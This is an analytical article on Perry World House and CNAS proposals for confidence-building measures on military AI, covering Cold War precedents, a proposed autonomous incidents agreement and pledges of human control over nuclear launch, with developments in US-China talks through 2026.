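# Perry World House proposals for confidence-building measures on military AI

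## The 2020 argument for confidence-building measures on military AI

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps mutually distrustful states take to lower the risk of a war neither wants, without giving up weapons. Examples include a telephone line between two leaders and advance notice of a large military exercise. The United States and the Soviet Union took many such steps during the Cold War. From 2020 on, a small group of researchers in the United States argued that governments should adapt CBMs to military artificial intelligence (AI). They worried about inadvertent war, which starts or grows through accident, misreading or loss of control without any government deliberately choosing it.

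Most of this work came out of Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre that dates from 2015 and aims to apply academic research to global policy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had earlier worked in the Pentagon, became its interim director in July 2019 and its director in February 2020 (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2020). Lauren Kahn, a research fellow, helped launch and run its project on emerging technologies. Horowitz and Kahn wrote an article with Casey Mahoney that appeared in the journal *Orbis* in 2020. Horowitz also wrote a report, published in January 2021, with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

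### What counts as a confidence-building measure

Horowitz and Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), define CBMs as unilateral, bilateral or multilateral actions that build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. A state can therefore take one alone, for instance by publishing its policy. They borrow a list of four types from Marie-France Desjardins, who wrote a short and sceptical study of the subject in the 1990s. The history of Cold War Europe in Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, supplies an example of each:

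- Information-sharing and communication: from 1975, European states gave one another 21 days' notice of large manoeuvres.
- Inspections and observers: under the Stockholm document of 1986, a state could demand to inspect another's military activities on the spot, and the other had no right of refusal. No country had to accept more than three such inspections a year.
- "Rules of the road" for military operations: the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set procedures to reduce harassment between ships, such as simulated attacks.
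- Limits on readiness and operations: the Stockholm document required one to two years' notice of the largest exercises. A government could still call an exercise an alert and announce it only as it began.

Horowitz and Scharre use "arms control" to mean agreements to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. A CBM normally leaves the arsenal unchanged but alters what the other side knows about it or how the forces behave. The two categories can overlap. Horowitz and Scharre's own list of CBMs includes a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, which fits their definition of arms control because it is a promise to forgo a capability. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) cites Desjardins as a sharp critic of expansive definitions of CBMs. The definition affects how one judges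 the proposals, since if any cautious act by any government counts as a CBM, there will always be successes to cite.

At a panel in March 2021, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz argued against going directly to arms control for AI. He said that AI is a general-purpose technology and that nobody had arms control for electricity, but that states could still "buy down risk" with transparency, common standards and rules of the road. His report with Scharre adds that weapons are harder to regulate the more useful they look for winning wars. Kerstin Vignard, who supported cyber negotiations at the United Nations, told the same panel that the prospects for binding rules of any kind were slim. Some governments had refused even to attend a partly virtual meeting on autonomous weapons during the pandemic.

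Another argument for CBMs is speed. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, point out that CBMs need fewer parties than a treaty does and put less of a government's credibility at stake. States can also modify or discard them more easily, a point for which the proceedings cite the *Orbis* article. This is useful when a technology changes every few months, but in a crisis a rival can't rely much on a measure that the other government can easily drop.

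### The Cold War precedent

In October 1962, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Both governments accepted afterwards that war was still possible. According to Horowitz and Scharre, they shared an interest in making sure that any war would be deliberate, not the result of an accident or a misunderstanding. In June 1963, they signed a memorandum setting up a direct line between their leaders. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation.

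These were bargains between two powers. The idea became formal and multilateral in 1975, when the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe produced the Helsinki Final Act. The United States, Canada and every European state except Albania took part. According to Darilek, the superpowers did not much welcome the Act's CBMs. Neutral and non-aligned countries pushed for them because they resented being excluded from separate talks between the two alliances. The Act called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and left the invitation of observers to the state holding the manoeuvre. It included no verification and was not legally binding.

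The modest Helsinki measures rested on the theory that openness about military activity should make governments less suspicious and less likely to misread one another, and so prevent wars that nobody intended. Critics immediately objected that an attacker could announce an exercise, even invite observers, and use the calm to prepare a surprise attack. They could soon also point to 1981, when the measures did not stop the Soviet Union from staging large exercises near the Polish border to intimidate reformers.

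European governments responded by asking for more. The Stockholm document made notification mandatory, doubled the notice to 42 days, and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Its compulsory inspections let each side check what the other had announced. The Vienna Document of 1990 extended the exchange of data to force deployments, major weapons programmes and military budgets, as Krepon (1998) recounts in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*.

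Rivals negotiated the stronger measures during some of the worst years of the Cold War, so friendship is evidently not a precondition. That is an encouraging precedent for AI. But the Cold War announcements were believable because inspectors could check them, for example by counting tanks, whereas Horowitz and Scharre concede that nobody can see from outside how a machine's software will behave. The precedent also doesn't prove that CBMs kept the peace, because nuclear deterrence operated throughout and no one can test what would have happened without measures such as the hotline.

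### Three routes to a war nobody chose

The case for new measures depends on AI making inadvertent war more likely. Horowitz and Kahn described three ways this might happen in "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures", a 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, and Shoker and colleagues restate them in a footnote. First, an AI system might malfunction. Second, leaders or operators might escalate a situation by using a system inappropriately. Third, uncertainty about how algorithms behave might make it harder for states to signal to their adversaries, and so make conflict more likely whatever the states intend.

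One of these risks is malfunction. In June 2020 Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, described the AI systems of the day as brittle, meaning that they worked well at the task and in the setting they were built for but were liable to fail outside it. In the same collection, the engineer Missy Cummings gave the example of an image-recognition program that correctly identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in their normal positions, but mistook them in unusual poses for such things as a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. War often presents unfamiliar situations, and there is little data on the events that matter most. A program meant to detect a nuclear attack, for example, has almost no real attacks to learn from. Governments that fear a rival will field a system first may also cut short the testing that would have exposed such faults.

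Inappropriate use can occur without a fault of that kind. People tend to trust a machine's output too much and stop checking it, a habit known as automation bias. An officer who would have questioned a colleague's report may pass on an algorithm's report unexamined, and a leader may apply a tool to a situation too complex for it. Horowitz (2026) later argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that overconfidence is worst early in the life of a technology, when people often believe that it works better than it does. Later the error can reverse, and they distrust a system that has become reliable. Overconfidence could do far more harm with an algorithm that identifies missile launches than with a calculator that splits a restaurant bill.

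Autonomous systems, which carry out some of their tasks without a human directing each action, can also make a country's signals harder to read. If one fires on another country's forces, that country has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the other government ordered the shot as a warning or the software did something no commander wanted. Horowitz and Scharre admit that human forces raise the same question, since soldiers also exceed their orders. They thought machines would make it worse, partly because a human officer can act sensibly on guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and the machines of 2021 could not. That part of the argument is weaker now, because today's language models routinely follow loosely worded instructions. But better software does not remove the ambiguity, since a more capable machine can do more things that an adversary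 might take for deliberate policy.

CBMs address failed signals more directly than the other two routes, malfunction and misuse. Failed signals are a problem between states, which can reduce it by exchanging information or agreeing on rules of behaviour. Malfunction and misuse arise inside one state's armed forces, where the obvious remedies are testing and training. An agreement with a rival can at most encourage those remedies or, if they fail, keep the problem from spreading by giving both sides a quick way to explain what happened.

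### The reasoning of the *Orbis* article

*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) is the fullest early statement of the case. It starts from the premise that warfare has implicit rules, which a new military technology may change. States find it hard to be certain how until they have combat experience with the technology. The paper supports this with historical analogies and treats the uncertainty itself as a danger to international stability.

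Experience of war would end states' uncertainty about military AI, but confidence-building measures (CBMs) are meant to help avoid war. The 2020 paper therefore proposes international dialogue that borrows from Cold War CBMs. It argues that dialogue may help states learn the implications of military AI faster, and so reduce the risk that their uncertainty leads to trouble.

The argument that rival governments can learn from talking about military AI is much more convincing for how a rival would react than for how a government's own machines will perform in battle. Neither side has experience with such machines, so the rival is no better informed about their performance. But the rival does know something about how it would react, or can be brought to think about it, and a conversation can bring this out. For example, a government could learn whether its rival would treat the loss of an uncrewed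 ship as it would treat the loss of a crewed one.

Around 1900 the great powers tried to regulate the weapons of the industrial age. According to CNAS, even when they correctly foresaw dangers such as poison gas and attack from the air, they often wrote rules that did not suit the forms these weapons later took, and restraint often collapsed once war began. Early talks on military AI are valuable because governments have little experience with the technology, but that inexperience also makes early rules likely to be wrong. This favours revisable measures over a fixed code.

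The *Orbis* article examines the conditions that led to the early CBMs and concludes that such measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them to current conditions. The hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both leaderships, and military AI has had no comparable crisis. Soviet and American negotiators dealt with ships and divisions that belonged to governments, whereas private companies build most of the large AI models, so Shoker and colleagues expect many CBMs to need companies as well as states. AI is also harder to define and count than missiles, because it may be part of a recruitment office, a drone or an early-warning centre.

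### The record since the Cold War

CBMs have also been used outside the US-Soviet rivalry, with results that Horowitz and Scharre describe as mixed. India and China have several, intended to prevent escalation on their disputed Himalayan border. These did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides generally refrained from using firearms, in line with agreements of 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the number of deaths down. Soldiers did fire shots on the border in September 2020, for the first time in years. If Horowitz and Scharre are right about the deaths, a rule about conduct still limited the harm when the wider effort to keep the peace failed, and a benefit of that size could reasonably support a case for CBMs on military AI.

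The example of Southeast Asia is less encouraging. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations runs a regional forum where governments discuss, among other things, the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The association works by consensus, so contested issues tend not to get past discussion. This is a caution for the *Orbis* argument, which relies heavily on dialogue, because governments can talk for decades without changing what their forces do.

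Of the three cases, cyberspace is the worst and the most like AI. States could not agree on basic definitions, and some wanted to avoid any limits on their behaviour. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that CBMs rely on shared interests to succeed, and that the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states behave in cyberspace. Military AI is also hard to define. Horowitz remarks that "artificial intelligence" almost always refers to what computers cannot yet do, so people stop using the label for a system once it works. If the great powers also come to value military AI mainly for what it lets them do to one another in secret, the proposals will probably fail as the cyber talks did.

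The 2020 argument assumes only that Washington and Beijing would both prefer not to be drawn into a war by accident. They need not agree on Taiwan, the use of AI or who should lead in it. Horowitz still relied on this premise in 2026. It is plausible but narrower than it looks, because a government may want to avoid war and still benefit from its rival's fear of one, as the Soviet Union did on the Polish border. Such a government has reason to keep its forces a little unpredictable.

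Desjardins's work gives another reason to doubt the bargain. According to its publisher, *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (Desjardins 2004), a reissue of her study, warns that the idea has been oversold and concludes that CBMs require the same painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states and are as likely to fail, with far fewer substantial results. This contradicts the claim that CBMs are quick and take little effort. The Cold War dates partly support both views. The hotline took less than a year, while the Stockholm document, with the inspections that gave it force, took more than six. It seems that light measures come quickly, and that measures a wary government could rely on take about as much effort as Desjardins said.

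Horowitz and Scharre called their measures "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion, set out the drawbacks of each, and said that they were not advocating any particular one. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) were more pointed in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on January 12, 2021, the same day as the report. They told the incoming administration that it had an opportunity to foster international cooperation and reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict while still pursuing American military leadership in AI, though Chinese or Russian readers might well have asked how cooperation and American leadership were compatible.

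## Rules for encounters between autonomous military systems

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre worked out one measure in particular detail, an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for encounters between one country's autonomous ships or aircraft and another country's forces. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on maritime prize law, a much older set of rules for warfare at sea. Both dealt with armed ships whose governments could not supervise every move.

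### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were shadowing and harassing each other at close quarters. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical nature of the talks and the negotiators' success in keeping them away from political attention. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

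Ships of the two navies had to stay well clear of each other and could not manoeuvre in ways that hindered the other side's formations. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) lists further commitments. Ships on surveillance had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Ships manoeuvring near one another had to use accepted international signals. The two navies also met regularly to review incidents.

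The Incidents at Sea agreement set no minimum distances. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the negotiators kept to general rules of conduct and left open whether to return to the question. General rules suit human captains, who can judge what "well clear" means in a given sea. Engineers who build an autonomous ship have to turn the phrase into a number or trust the software to judge it, and two navies may do this differently. An agreement for autonomous systems would therefore probably need more precise terms.

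CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific, concludes that the 1972 agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them. Soviet warships were still bumping American ones in 1988. The naval historian David Winkler took a more favourable view in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), describing a Russian fighter's barrel roll around an American plane and the buzzing of a US destroyer as "rare hiccups" in 44 years. Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the agreement lowered the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". Winkler's and Horowitz's judgements are compatible, because a low number of incidents does not show how many the agreement prevented. Navies evidently thought such rules worth having, since twelve NATO members, including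 the United States, signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### Prize law

Prize law began in the 12th century, and European states developed it between the 15th and 19th. It governed how ships, including privateers (private vessels licensed by a government to attack enemy shipping), treated one another in wartime. The rules covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, how much force was allowed, what happened to cargo and how to keep crews safe.

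A government could not send new orders to a privateer on the far side of an ocean, so it had to set limits on the ship's conduct beforehand. The same is true of a drone whose radio link has failed or whose operators have deliberately sent it out of contact. The comparison is weaker on responsibility, because a court could hold a privateer's captain to account for an unlawful seizure, but a drone has no captain. The agreement would need to state explicitly that the government that deployed the drone is responsible for its conduct.

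### What the agreement would contain

States would share information about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Their armed forces would also be able to consult each other, possibly through a hotline for incidents in progress. If one side sent an autonomous vessel into contested waters, the other could ask how it was likely to behave. Horowitz and Scharre see an advantage in doing this privately, because officers on a closed line are under less pressure to save face than politicians making public statements.

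The core would be a set of rules for how the systems behave. Horowitz and Scharre thought the rules should be written down so that everyone knew what to expect, but need not be legally binding. If negotiations failed, a single government could announce how its own systems would act.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed two measures alongside the agreement. One is to mark systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous they are. The other is to keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two states claim. Governments might refuse to close a disputed area because staying out could look like giving up a claim, and disputed areas are the most dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expected closures to work best where states already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for keeping their forces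 apart.

### Self-enforcing rules and visible behaviour

No international authority could punish a navy for breaking these rules, so Horowitz and Scharre want rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. They cite two examples from the laws of war, the bans on perfidy (such as pretending to surrender to attack) and on refusing to take prisoners. An enemy will stop accepting real surrenders from an army that fakes them, and will fight to the end against an army that kills those who surrender.

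Perry World House's possible rule for autonomous systems is a "shoot-second posture", in which a system fires only after someone has fired at it. If every state adopted it, nobody would have a reason to shoot first and the result could be stable. The proposal compares announcing such a policy to telling other drivers that you will keep to the right and suggesting that they do the same. The comparison holds if both sides mainly want to avoid a crash, but not if one hopes to frighten the other off the road, roughly as the Soviet captains who bumped American ships did.

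Rules about behaviour also avoid much of the verification problem, because anyone nearby can see where a foreign drone goes and whether it keeps its distance, even though they cannot read its software. The 2024 CNAS study lists what a rival could check by observation: position, speed, markings, broadcasts, everyday conduct and, on some systems, weapons. A rival could not readily check whether a person was steering by remote control, what the system would do if attacked, or how many small drones were in the area.

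Two of the 2021 proposals are hard to reconcile with this list. A rival can see a marking but cannot confirm the degree of autonomy it indicates, and it cannot confirm a shoot-second policy until one side fires. At the 2021 CNAS panel, Kerstin Vignard argued that governments should not wait until they can verify everything before reducing risks, because that would take years. Her argument is reasonable for measures that do little harm if the other side cheats, such as giving notice of a deployment, but it is harder to accept when a captain has to rely on a rival's promise for the crew's safety.

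### An encounter with and without rules

Suppose an uncrewed American ship is crossing waters that China claims, and a Chinese patrol vessel comes out to meet it. No special rules govern the encounter. The American ship turns towards the patrol vessel.

The Chinese captain can see the turn and perhaps a gun. He cannot tell whether an operator in Hawaii ordered the turn, the navigation software chose an odd route, or something has broken. He also does not know how close he can go before the ship fires. The American officers know how the software is supposed to respond, but if they have lost the link, they cannot see what the ship is doing or recall it. They cannot tell whether the patrol wants to look at the ship, attack it, or seize it, as China did with a US Navy underwater drone in 2016. If either vessel fires, both governments have to guess what the other intended.

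Now suppose Washington gave Beijing the ship's route and dates a week earlier and declared that the ship would fire only if fired upon. The captain knows the ship's presence is deliberate. If he believes the declaration, he can treat the turn as clumsy navigation and has a reason not to shoot. If the ship fires first anyway, Beijing can infer that either the software failed or the declaration was false, and it has someone to call. Washington can also infer more from a shot at its ship, because the Chinese side knew what would follow and can less easily excuse the shot as a misunderstanding.

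The captain cannot know whether the software would mistake a flare or a warning shot for an attack. The declaration also does not cover ramming, jamming or towing the ship away. An American drone was lost over the Black Sea in March 2023 without a shot being fired, after a Russian fighter dumped fuel in its path and then collided with it. A patrol might even provoke the ship on purpose to learn from its reaction how a rival has programmed its systems.

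A shoot-second policy also has a drawback for Washington. A human commander who comes under fire can hold fire while diplomats talk, but a ship that automatically fires back removes that choice. The policy's stability also depends on how reliable the sensors are, and errors matter more when both vessels are uncrewed. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of mistaking something harmless for an attack, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1 in 5,000 per encounter and about 18% over 1,000 encounters. The mistaken vessel would fire, and the other would return fire as its government had promised.

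### Where the rules could fail

Submarines show what can happen when a new weapon makes an old rule dangerous to follow. In the First World War, submarines could attack merchant ships very effectively, but to comply with prize law they had to surface, where they were vulnerable. Governments had tried to regulate submarines, but the rules did not change and the incentive to break them was too strong, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

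The same could happen to autonomous systems in a war between the United States and China. The 2024 CNAS study argues that missiles favour whichever navy attacks effectively first, and that each side would try to cut the other's communications, so both would want weapons that can fight without them. Horowitz's 2026 article accepts that an autonomous incidents agreement would work best in peacetime. That limit is sensible, but it leaves out the most dangerous period, a crisis in which neither government knows whether it is still at peace.

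A light that marks a system as autonomous is less believable than a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, because a government could switch the light on or off to suit itself. Even honest markings can mislead. Many systems change modes during a mission, and trained operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated equipment. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

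The record between the United States and China is the most direct test of such agreements. The two governments signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Dangerous incidents continued, including a near-collision in 2018 and another close pass in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the agreements at least show that the two sides can negotiate on preventing accidents. They also cite a February 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army. Zhou called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example. According to China Focus' *China and the US* (2020), a serving officer could not have published such an article without the defence ministry's permission.

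Zhou's later writing helps to explain why the incidents continued. His South China Morning Post article *US and China should learn from the Cold War* describes more than two decades of talks in which Americans wanted to discuss how to make close encounters safer, while the Chinese answered that encounters in Chinese waters should stop. Rules for safe encounters do not settle who may operate in those waters. The dispute would extend to autonomous systems, and closed areas could make it worse by giving China, for drones, part of the exclusion it has long wanted for ships.

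After he retired, Zhou again called for a US-China version of the 1972 agreement. Drew Thompson, a former US defence official, was sceptical. He said in the South China Morning Post's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* that the US and the Soviet Union negotiated theirs after coming to the brink of war in 1962.

### Later proposals and the position in 2026

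The 2024 CNAS study shifted the focus from a new agreement to amending existing ones. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), a *War on the Rocks* article, explains why they need amending. The 2014 memorandum and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a multinational set of rules, both define warships in a way that appears to exclude uncrewed ones. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but it contains no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls.

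Shugart sets out three ways to close the gaps. The United States could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed systems. It could negotiate small amendments with China. Or it could seek a fuller agreement that includes a signal for a drone that has "gone rogue" and areas where drones would have to be unarmed during a crisis. The signal would help after a genuine failure, but a government could also use it to disown an attack it had ordered.

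These proposals are more practical than the 2021 version because they start from texts China has already accepted. They are also weaker, because under the CNAS study's proposal either side could exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from every rule except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. Chinese officials tend to want trust before they agree to verification, while Western governments hope to build trust through it.

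Scenario exercises gave Shugart another reason for caution about an incidents agreement. In a full crisis, both sides might set the rules aside because drones are useful for limited confrontation. Shooting one down kills no one, so a government can show resolve and its rival can accept the loss without going to war. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Strict protection for drones might remove this option and push governments towards riskier ways of showing resolve. But shooting down drones is still dangerous, because the two sides may not agree on how little a drone is worth.

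No government is publicly known to have concluded an autonomous incidents agreement by late 2026, and Horowitz's article of that year still treats one as a possibility. The closest official activity concerns the older rules. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) announced that American and Chinese officers met in Honolulu on May 28 and 29, 2026, under the 1998 agreement. They reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules since their previous meeting, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel could serve as the hotline Horowitz and Scharre wanted, but the officers using it would still need agreed rules on what an uncrewed ship may do.

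## Human control of nuclear launch and the US-China talks

The 2021 CNAS report also proposed two measures for nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers would agree to have a human make every decision to launch, and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, aircraft or other vehicles that return from their missions.

### What the two measures would allow and forbid

The launch pledge would rule out any automatic trigger for nuclear use. The best-known example is a "dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself if an attack has killed the country's leaders. Horowitz's 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that a country could still use AI to find patterns in early-warning data, or to watch another state's nuclear forces, without breaking the pledge if a human decided on the launch.

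The platform ban covers uncrewed submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers that carry nuclear weapons and are meant to return. It exempts missiles, bombs and torpedoes because they have always travelled to their targets without a crew. The ban applies to remotely piloted vehicles as well as autonomous ones, because a crew on board can physically stop a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the radio link.

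| Case | Launch pledge | Platform ban |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launched on a leader's order | Allowed | Allowed |
| Automatic retaliation by a "dead hand" | Forbidden | Not covered |
| AI that analyses early-warning data | Allowed | Not covered |
| Remotely piloted bomber with nuclear weapons | Allowed if a human orders each launch | Forbidden |
| One-way nuclear torpedo | Allowed if a human orders each launch | Allowed |

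Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, is hard to classify under the ban. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre mentioned it, under its earlier name Status-6, as a sign that Russia might want such weapons. In 2026, Horowitz described it as more a torpedo than a platform, although in theory it could wait for years near an enemy's coast. If it counts as a torpedo, the ban does not cover it, even though a nuclear weapon left alone at sea for years is very close to what the ban is supposed to prevent.

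Horowitz and Scharre thought American support was possible because senior officers had spoken in favour of such limits. General Robin Rand, then head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that the Air Force planned to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea of an American dead hand. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a state that wants human control for its own reasons can promise it without first verifying what others do. This makes the launch pledge easier to offer than rules for encounters at sea, where each side depends on the other's promise.

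### The case for automatic retaliation

A government that fears a decapitating strike may have a sound reason to want a dead hand, a system that would retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed before they could give the order. Attackers would know that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. Leaders could also wait out a doubtful warning, because the weapons would fire even if they died. Without that assurance, they would have minutes to choose between launching on what may be a false alarm and perhaps losing the chance to respond. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that ruling out dead hands might give some states a stronger incentive to strike first or to launch on a false alarm.

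According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, the Soviet Perimeter system would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to launch. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. As described, the system still involved people at the final stage, so a government could claim that it satisfied a pledge of human control. To exclude such a system, the pledge would have to specify which human decides and how free that person is to refuse.

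Both sides can cite the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American attack and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Supporters of the pledge can argue that a human caught a machine's mistake. A defender of the dead hand could reply that the danger was that frightened leaders might have acted on a false report, and that assured retaliation relieves the pressure to do so. The dispute depends on whether a dead hand would launch by mistake more often than a frightened leader would, and there is almost no data on either.

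Horowitz and Scharre respond to a narrower worry, that a state might sign the pledge and secretly keep its dead hand. They think this would harm the other side relatively little, because most states would presumably sign only if the pledge already matched how they made launch decisions. They are right on this narrow point, since a state that wants humans in charge anyway gives nothing up by signing, and a rival's cheating puts it at no new disadvantage. A hidden dead hand could still malfunction and start a nuclear war, but that risk exists without a pledge too.

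The same reply makes the pledge look weak. If only states that don't want a dead hand sign, the pledge will remove few dead hands. It also offers nothing to a government that fears a decapitation strike, because that government has the same reason to launch early whether or not its rivals keep the pledge.

A similar objection applies to the platform ban. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer with uncrewed submarines that can stay at sea for months, and Horowitz granted in 2026 that such submarines might make a nuclear balance more stable. The 2021 answer was that no nuclear state was known to deploy such platforms, and that governments find it easier to give up weapons they do not have. Governments could also reverse the decision later, which makes the ban easier to accept but less reassuring to a rival.

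### Second-strike confidence and who would sign

In a 2026 article, Horowitz builds a theory around this fear of decapitation. The theory concerns second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on it. AI may give a nuclear force more speed and endurance but make it less reliable. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from the speed and has good reason to avoid the errors, while a state that doubts it can retaliate has more to gain and may accept the risk. So, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

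The theory would help explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted. He links Russia's interest in uncrewed bombers and submarines to a belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocratic rulers may favour automation because they often distrust their own soldiers, and a machine will not refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime.

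Horowitz warns that governments that doubt their ability to retaliate may be reluctant to join an agreement on human control of nuclear launch. If he is right, the pledge will mostly attract the states that need it least. He lists the United States, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers that have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan are not on the list, which is consistent with his warning.

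Russia, however, does not fit the theory easily. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, which should make it confident that it could retaliate. The theory can explain Russia's behaviour only by appealing to how its leaders feel about their position, which outsiders cannot measure. Horowitz calls this an empirical question and admits that there is hardly any evidence yet.

A government could also lose confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike if drones could track its mobile missile launchers on land or sensors in narrow seas could detect its submarines. Horowitz doubts that either will soon make a disarming strike practical, because launchers keep moving while the attacker relays their position and watching the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors. But a government can fear such a strike before it is actually vulnerable to one. If his theory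 is right, limiting efforts to track a rival's submarines might do more than a pledge would to keep humans in control of that rival's nuclear weapons.

### Official wording from 2022 to 2024

The United States made its own commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Defense Department statement of nuclear policy, to keep "a 'human in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is broader than the 2021 launch pledge in one respect, because "informing" covers the warnings and analysis that a president receives. It doesn't specify what the human must do, how much time that person needs, or whether a nuclear-armed aircraft must have a crew. Shanahan had taken much the same position three years earlier, so Horowitz and Scharre need not have influenced the wording.

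Washington then tried to make the principle international. The first text of the Political Declaration, a US-led, non-binding set of principles on military AI, appeared in February 2023 and included a provision on nuclear weapons decisions. By November, when the United States announced the first 31 countries to endorse a revised text, the provision had been removed. The broadest agreement on military AI at that time therefore had no commitment on nuclear weapons decisions, the use of AI that could do the most damage. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, records the removal but gives no reason.

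Kahn proposed that nuclear powers make a separate commitment to human control of nuclear launch. She thought this "could be an easy win" because the United States already had the principle in writing and Britain and France followed it in practice. But because those three governments would not have to change anything, the commitment would not reduce the danger much until other nuclear powers joined.

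In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes these words from the White House account of their meeting. The statement closely resembles what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed and what Kahn had asked for, but the resemblance and timing do not show that either government took the idea from them.

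The 2024 sentence is narrower than the Nuclear Posture Review because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention early warning, the systems that carry out a launch order, or uncrewed platforms. It also does not define control or provide a means of verification. A leader who approves a launch within minutes because an algorithm indicates an attack complies with the wording, even if automation bias means that the algorithm's output in effect determined the decision. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute still regarded the principle as an important point of agreement, though she saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

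### Talks between experts

In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries meet without representing their governments, so they can test ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer. They can also keep talking when officials stop. The last official US-China talks on AI under Biden took place in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complained that more than two years had passed without another round. Over the same period, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, had a dialogue on AI and national security that began in 2019.

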